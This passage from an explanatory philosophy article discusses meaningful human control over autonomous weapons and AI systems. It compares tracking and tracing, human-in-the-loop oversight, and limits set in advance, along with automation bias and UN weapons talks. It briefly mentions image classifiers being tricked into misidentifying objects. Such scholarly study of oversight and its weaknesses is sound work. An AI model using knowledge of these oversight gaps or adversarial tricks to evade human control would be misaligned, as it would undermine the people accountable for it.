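Veluwenkamp describes three ways forward for supporters of the account. They could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but this would mean rejecting many forms of consequentialism, which are popular with both philosophers and non-philosophers. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but they would then have to justify the tracking condition without relying on theories of individual responsibility. Or they could stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use only tracing for that. Veluwenkamp considers this third option the most plausible.

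Tracking would then be a standard for a system's behaviour. The van would have to respond to the road and to any reasons for braking or swerving, while tracing would determine who is responsible for the result. This is a sensible way to treat the unlawful attack, since the weapon fails the standard and responsibility traces to the commander. But if Veluwenkamp is right that the account should identify who is responsible, tracing needs a more detailed definition than the 2018 one, which doesn't divide responsibility when several people qualify.

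The proposal also makes tracking less specific to human control. Kozlovski describes tracking as a form of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the right goals and values. A machine could act on the right goals and values without anyone directing it, and only the tracing condition would then keep it from counting as under human control.

### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

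Veluwenkamp's later work with Frank Hindriks also separates a machine's behaviour from the question of blame. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that responsibility gaps don't exist, because some harms are blameless and for the rest we can indirectly blame designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who made the machine's operation possible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, add that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did but it is impossible to blame any human. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can't be a reason to do something impossible.

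This argument depends heavily on the definition. Matthias can say without contradiction that nobody had enough control over his Mars vehicle to be fairly held responsible, because he doesn't have to add that blame would be fitting. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp could still say that the loss of the vehicle was a blameless accident, or that someone was indirectly at fault, but they would then be disagreeing about the case and not about whether the concept makes sense.

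Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is a *control gap*, in which an agent's causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is their name for what Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control, and they judge how much of it an agent needs by the risk to other people. A sober driver who crashes because the sun dazzles her may have exposed others only to an acceptable risk, but a drunk driver exposes them to an unacceptable one even if he hits no one. A machine can also have a control gap before anything goes wrong, and those who design and regulate it have a duty to close the gap.

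Meaningful human control is one of four ways to do this, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks recommend it for machines that still have operators. The others are to make the machine a moral agent, to add safety barriers, and to restrict where it operates, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2024) object that the theory would permit any machine that makes fewer mistakes than humans. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines, because we might forgive human weaknesses that a machine doesn't need to have.

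In these terms, the commander's weapon has a control gap and the commander is to blame for using it, so the two verdicts are compatible. Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) changes the terminology again, replacing the single notion of a responsibility gap with "epistemic responsibility gaps", which concern uncertainty about who is to blame, and "control misalignments".

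### When the reasons don't settle the matter

Normative reasons, whoever has them, may not determine what a system should do. Kozlovski uses the term *reasons underdetermination* for cases where the reasons make neither option better but don't make the two equally good either. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would make law the better choice, but for many people it wouldn't settle the matter.

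In Raz's example, both careers remain reasonable choices even after careful comparison. The lack of a unit for measuring a career's value doesn't fully explain this difficulty. Justice has no unit either, but an immigration policy that rejects applicants because of their names is clearly less just than one with fair quotas.

Kozlovski argues that this is a problem for several ways of making the tracking condition precise. Veluwenkamp's normative reasons often fail to settle a choice. A moral operational design domain excludes some considerations, but those that remain can still leave two acceptable options. The proximity scale could always produce an answer if each reason had a numerical score, but designers would then be assuming a unit of measurement that may not exist. Kozlovski imagines software that advises an officer on how to respond to a mutiny over unpaid wages. The officer has to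 weigh justice against expedience, and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski finds it absurd to think that a calculation could reveal the one best response.

The criticism of the proximity scale is partly unfair. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio only put reasons in order, which doesn't require numerical scores, and their two-step rule lets a more distal reason prevail regardless of how much either reason weighs. But the rule can't resolve conflicts between reasons that are about equally distant, as justice and reconciliation seem to be.

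Tracking may also demand less than Kozlovski assumes. A system could choose either acceptable option and still respond to reasons, as long as it would switch if reasons decisively favoured the other. That is probably good enough for one choice between two routes home, but it is less satisfactory when software makes the same choice thousands of times. If the software always favours the younger of two patients when other considerations don't settle the matter, it is applying a policy that someone should have to defend.

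Kozlovski's example of organ allocation shows how underdetermination also affects tracing. A system recommends giving an organ to patient A instead of patient B, and the doctor follows the recommendation. If the system cites A's age or number of children, the doctor may be able to check that it didn't use an obviously bad reason, which might be enough for her to be accountable. But other facts favour B, so she still can't explain why A should have the organ *rather than* B. The choice also may not reflect her own values. Since both options look reasonable, she has little incentive to question the recommendation, and she may gradually stop feeling that the decision is hers.

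A doctor who chose without software would also have no decisive reason to give, but she could honestly say that both patients had a strong claim and that she made the choice. To say this honestly when using the system, she needs to know that the reasons didn't decide the case and how the system chose between the patients. A hospital that knowingly adopted a rule for such cases could answer for it, just as a person who knowingly tosses a coin answers for the result. Kozlovski likewise thinks that if designers build in a way to resolve these cases, doctors will need clear information about the trade-offs it makes.

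Kozlovski names two possible remedies but leaves developing them to future research. One, *precisification*, treats the problem as vagueness and resolves it by choosing one legitimate meaning of an unclear comparison. For example, "balder" could mean having fewer hairs or having more bare scalp, and choosing one meaning may settle which of two men is balder. Designers could likewise choose one meaning of "greater medical need", but the choice would be arbitrary, and different meanings might favour different patients.

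The other remedy, *commitment*, comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. She thinks that when neither option is better and they aren't equal, a person can create a new reason to choose one by committing to it. The would-be clarinettist, for example, makes music part of who she is. It is doubtful that software can commit in this sense, and Chang proposes that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for human input. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) questions whether this is necessary, since people have long accepted decisions from ordinary computer programs that can't recognise a hard choice. A hospital may have time to consult a doctor, but a car with half a second to choose between braking and swerving can't wait, so its designers would have to make the commitment in advance on behalf of strangers.

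## Human in the loop and limits set in advance as rival kinds of control

Two other views of control compete with the tracking and tracing account. Some critics of autonomous weapons want a *human in the loop*, someone who takes part in each decision while the system is running, because they think nobody should decide far in advance whether to kill a person. Other writers favour *control by design*, in which people fix in advance what a machine may do, where and when. For example, a car with half a second to choose between braking and swerving depends on what its designers decided beforehand.

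### A human decision for each attack

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that the philosopher Peter Asaro requires a human operator to take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Article 36 and Human Rights Watch also wanted human control over individual attacks. In a 2016 report quoted in Wood's *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch concluded that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee such control. In military usage, a human is "on the loop" if the system acts by itself but the human can override it at any time. A system is "off the loop" if nobody can guide or stop it after launch. Asaro's requirement excludes every off-the-loop weapon and any on-the-loop weapon that starts attacks by itself.

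The expert group at the United Nations weapons talks dropped "meaningful human control" from its drafts, which by 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The text it adopted on 4 September 2026 concerns weapons that can engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", according to EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards' from UN*, Yu (2026) reports anonymous claims that American and Russian diplomats deleted a requirement of "predictable and reliable" operation. In November the member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

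In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) describe three roles that could make a person's presence matter. One is the "fail-safe actor", who catches mistakes that the machine can't. Testers have tricked image-recognition systems into mistaking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A machine could make fewer mistakes overall than soldiers do and still make some that any soldier would have noticed.

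The human is also an "accountability attractor", a person who can be held responsible when something goes wrong. Convicting someone of a war crime requires proof of intent or knowledge. If a weapon picked the wrong target, its commander may plausibly say the error was unforeseeable, and the programmers can say they couldn't test for every battlefield. Amoroso and Tamburrini don't think state compensation would solve this problem, because it repairs damage but doesn't condemn what a particular person did, as a criminal conviction does.

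Finally, as a "moral agency enactor", the human makes sure that a moral agent decides whether to take a life. Amoroso and Tamburrini draw here on Robert Sparrow, who finds it profoundly disrespectful to kill someone when nobody has decided that this person should die. The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a machine following its program is no more disrespectful than a lion is to its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that she reduces a decision about someone's life to a check on whether the target is legitimate. Her comparison also leaves out the people who send the machine, who have no counterpart in the lion's case. But this doesn't clearly help Asaro, because a commander who sends a weapon against a particular target has decided to attack it, even if the decision came hours before the explosion.

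Amoroso and Tamburrini don't insist on a human decision for every attack. They reject any single rule for all weapons, partly because requiring such a decision would forbid automatic defences against incoming shells and missiles, and hardly anyone objects to those defences. They think it may be enough that a person can intervene in these cases. They propose requiring a high level of human control by default. States could agree internationally on exceptions for specific weapons and uses, if less control would still let humans fill all three roles.

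### Why presence is not enough

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being in the loop isn't sufficient for control. In an example they take from Horowitz and Scharre, an operator who only presses a button when a light goes on is in the loop, but has no information with which to judge whether to press it. An operator may also be able to influence one part of a process while the morally important part happens elsewhere. Other operators have many controls but don't understand what the machine can do, or can't respond properly under pressure.

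Supporters of the human in the loop can accept all this. Article 36 always asked for more than someone to press a button. The harder question is whether a well-informed operator would use the information.

Amoroso and Tamburrini give two reasons to doubt human oversight. As weapons get faster, a supervisor has less time to evaluate what they are doing, and eventually the supervision becomes a formality. Robbins's drivers had a similar problem when they couldn't take over quickly enough after an alert. People also tend to trust a machine's decisions too much, which psychologists call *automation bias*, and this gets worse when a person's only role is to override the machine. A rule requiring human approval can therefore leave the machine's choices almost unchanged. Oversight can still be useful, but an operator with two seconds and a screen is in a much worse position than one with several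 minutes and an independent source of information.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also deny that control always requires someone close to the action in space and time. They largely agreed with Asaro about the weapons of 2018, though. Those weapons could not reliably distinguish civilians from civilians who appear to be taking part in armed resistance, so one that started attacks without supervision in an unstructured setting would not be under meaningful human control. Unlike Asaro, they hold that a weapon would no longer need a human decision close to the time of the attack if better technology, training and restrictions on use allowed it to meet both the tracking and tracing conditions.

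### Control before use

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as requirements for designing the machine, its surroundings and the institutions around it, so it would be misleading to contrast their account with control by design. The disagreement is about whether to try to make a system respond to the reasons that come up or to restrict it so that its users know roughly what it will do.

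Roorda, whose argument Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, thinks that existing military procedures provide control through limits set in advance. NATO has a process for choosing targets and the means of attacking them. If commanders follow it properly, they will use an autonomous weapon only where it will behave as they intend. If they use it anywhere else, they are culpable for that decision and therefore responsible for the result. Roorda concludes that in both cases the weapon is under meaningful human control and there is no accountability gap.

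Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that such rules are a necessary part of control, but they doubt that the current ones are enough. A procedure may require a commander to consider everything on Saxon's list, but it can't guarantee that the commander is able to. People who depend on computers for decisions may also feel less responsible for the consequences. This reply depends on facts about commanders that better training could change, so it doesn't refute Roorda's general approach.

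Amoroso and Tamburrini have an objection that training wouldn't remove. They criticise the Dutch government's view that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack. That may work for a fixed target in a well-mapped place. But some weapons circle for hours looking for a radar signal, and in that time the enemy can move the radar next to a school. They discuss a definition by Johannes Himmelreich, on which a commander controls an outcome if

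1. there is an order the commander can give;
2. if the commander gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
3. if the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

To know that they have this control, commanders need to be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one they planned for. The more crowded and changeable the real battlefield is, the less confident they can be. Limits on time and place therefore matter a great deal, since conditions usually change less in ten minutes than in nine hours.

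Robbins's proposal to confine a system to inputs, outputs and settings that people understand extends this approach to civilian AI. The machine needs to do less than it would under tracking. In his example, a skin cancer detector doesn't need to recognise that a patient falls outside its competence, because the doctor can. This places a greater burden on people, who have to find out what the limits are and remember them.

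### Wood's thermostat

Wood makes the fullest case for limits set in advance and argues that the tracking condition is mistaken. Wood gives the example of setting an office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, which then adjusts the heating and air conditioning to keep the room at that temperature. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may fall ill if the room is too cold. This is a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat can't detect it. Wood thinks the thermostat is obviously still under its owner's control. If so, people can control a system that tracks no moral reasons.

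To answer the objection that a thermostat is merely automatic and so shows nothing about autonomous systems, Wood imagines a smarter one that uses sensors and machine learning to keep the room at what *feels* like 72 degrees to its owner. On the day of the meeting the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. Wood says that even if the owner can change the settings only early in the morning, the owner hasn't lost control and has simply failed in a moral obligation, perhaps through forgetfulness.

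Wood gives a second example to distinguish control from good results. Someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has no control over where each bullet lands, but does control the gun and uses that control with criminal negligence. Wood argues that if uncertainty about where the bullets land removed control of the gun, a strong wind would remove it too.

This example helps Wood less than the thermostat does. The shooter is responsible for the injuries, but we can explain that by tracing them to the decision to fire, without adding that the shooter controlled the bullets. The example supports the view that responsibility is possible without tracking, which Veluwenkamp also found plausible, but it doesn't show that control is possible without tracking.

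### Bans in disguise

Wood also criticises the demand for control over individual attacks. Some writers present meaningful human control as a condition that an autonomous weapon could meet, but define it so that no off-the-loop weapon could. Wood calls this a ban in disguise. The definition would also exclude automatic missile defences, some of which have to work without human oversight to be effective. It might also exclude older weapons that scatter many warheads over an area, if each warhead counts as a separate attack. Wood notes that "attack" has a broader meaning in international law, where it refers to a concerted effort that can include many strikes.

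The word "disguise" is a little unfair to Human Rights Watch, which said that its standard required a ban, and Wood acknowledges that these groups have campaigned openly for one. Nor is a definition wrong just because it excludes a whole class of weapons, since perhaps nobody can control them. Wood's objection is a good one because many people who worry about autonomous weapons would still say that a ship's crew controls its missile defences. Asaro's supporters could make an exception for weapons that don't target people. That may be sensible policy, but the exception depends on what the weapon is for, and a human decision near the time of firing would no longer be essential to control.

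Wood's alternative uses Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", where people define the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks humans need to be in the policy loop. They can limit the hardware, for instance by giving a weapon a short range or making it shut down after an hour. They can choose a time and place where civilians are unlikely to be present. And they can set the criteria for a target, such as requiring several sensors to agree or listing things the weapon must not hit.

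A weapon might be able to tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users shouldn't send it near a building site or into farmland during working hours, but they might use it at night when no farmers are about. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood says, the users still controlled the weapon, just as a soldier controls a grenade without controlling every fragment. Wood assumes that users act in good faith and that the machine doesn't keep learning in the field. Launching the weapon isn't enough for control, because users must also understand the system enough to foresee its effects reasonably well and know how to narrow them.

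### Extending the will and handing it over

When people meet these requirements, Wood calls the machine a *will-extending* system. The person decides what to achieve, then uses the machine to achieve it. A *will-offloading* system produces a judgement first, and the person defers to it. Wood's main example is software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets to military staff. The software can't fire anything, and a human approves every strike. But staff may come to trust it more than themselves, and because its recommendation comes first, it shapes how they think about everything afterwards. Wood concludes that people who simply defer in this way "are not meaningfully controlling anything".

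So a system with a human in every loop may be under less human control than one with no human in the loop. This supports the 2018 claim that a human's presence isn't enough. It also explains what is wrong with the button-presser better than lack of information does, because an analyst may have a lot of information and still let the software decide.

Wood offers the distinction only as a first sketch, and it seems to describe how people use systems more than kinds of system. Wood accepts that good design and training can keep decision-support software from replacing its users' judgement. Conversely, a commander who accepts a manufacturer's default settings without thinking hands a good deal of judgement to someone else, even though the weapon then carries out the commander's order. Wood's abstract goes too far in calling off-the-loop systems that extend their users' wills "inherently subject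 to meaningful human control". By Wood's own standard, that depends on how well a particular user understands the system.

Foresight and precautions may also not amount to control. Someone who releases a venomous snake may know exactly what it will do, so the snake extends that person's will in Wood's sense, but it still isn't under their control. Wood's account is about machines, which execute programs that people wrote, and perhaps this is why a machine can be under someone's control when the snake isn't. If so, control depends partly on what happens inside the machine, and not only on limits on its surroundings.

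### Does the whole system track?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a good reply to Wood's thermostat example. Their tracking condition requires the whole sociotechnical system, here the owner, the thermostat and the office together, to respond to moral reasons. An owner who remembered the colleague would have turned up the heating that morning. Guidance control requires only the ability to respond to reasons, and one lapse of memory doesn't show that the owner lacks it. On this reading, Wood's example isn't a case of control without tracking.

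The 2018 example of separate lanes for automated cars differs from this reply because a car in its own lane never faces the reasons it can't respond to. The equivalent for the thermostat would be an office that never has visitors. Once the colleague is on the way, the reason has arisen and somebody has to respond to it.

Now suppose the colleague phones at noon to arrange a meeting at two, but the thermostat accepts changes only in the early morning. The owner knows of a reason to change the setting but can't change it. Wood would still say the thermostat is under control. On the 2018 account, tracking fails for the afternoon because the owner and the thermostat together no longer respond to a reason that matters. The 2018 account seems to describe the case better, since the owner is in much the same position as the pilot who can't override a collision avoidance system.

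A defender of tracking could avoid even this result by pointing out that the owner can move the meeting to a warmer room, but this counts the rest of the building as part of the system. If defenders may keep adding people and surroundings until something responds to human reasons, nearly every machine will pass the tracking test. Even the weapon in the unlawful attack would pass, because its commander could have left it in storage.

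Two restrictions would prevent this. The first is to count only people who can still affect what the machine does when the reason arises, or who have arranged things so that it won't arise. The second, which comes from Nozick's conditionals, is to consider what would happen if things were different. If a cyclist could easily stray into the car's lane, the car has to be able to respond to one. A solid barrier might make straying too unlikely to matter, but a painted line wouldn't. The 2018 definition is less precise, but it does require people to be able to demonstrate and verify a system's responsiveness, and engineers could check how often cyclists enter the lane.

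With these restrictions, known limits are one way to satisfy the tracking condition. The tank-hunting weapon that people use only at night, far from farms and building sites, is like the car in its own lane. The three views still give different answers about particular cases:

| Case | Human decision each time | Tracking and tracing | Limits set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator who presses a button when a light goes on | Controlled if presence is enough, but not on Article 36's stricter version | Not controlled, because the operator would press it whatever the reasons against | Not controlled by the operator, who defers to the machine |
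| Automatic missile defence | Not controlled, because nobody approves each shot | Controlled if it responds to the relevant reasons where it operates, and someone understands it and answers for it | Controlled if its users understand its limits and set it up accordingly |
| Thermostat | Not controlled, because nobody approves each change | Controlled if the owner can still adjust it when a reason arises | Controlled, even if the owner forgets the colleague |

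An error by a missile defence system shows where the last two columns differ. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of the Falklands War, a British naval system classed an incoming missile as friendly because Britain's allies used the same type. They count this as a failure of tracking because the system responded to the missile's type, while the crew cared about who had fired it. By Wood's standard, whether the crew had control would depend on what they knew. If they had no idea that the system sorted missiles by type, they didn't understand it well enough to control it, so both accounts would find a failure of control. If they knew and accepted the risk, Wood would say that they controlled a tool with a known weakness.
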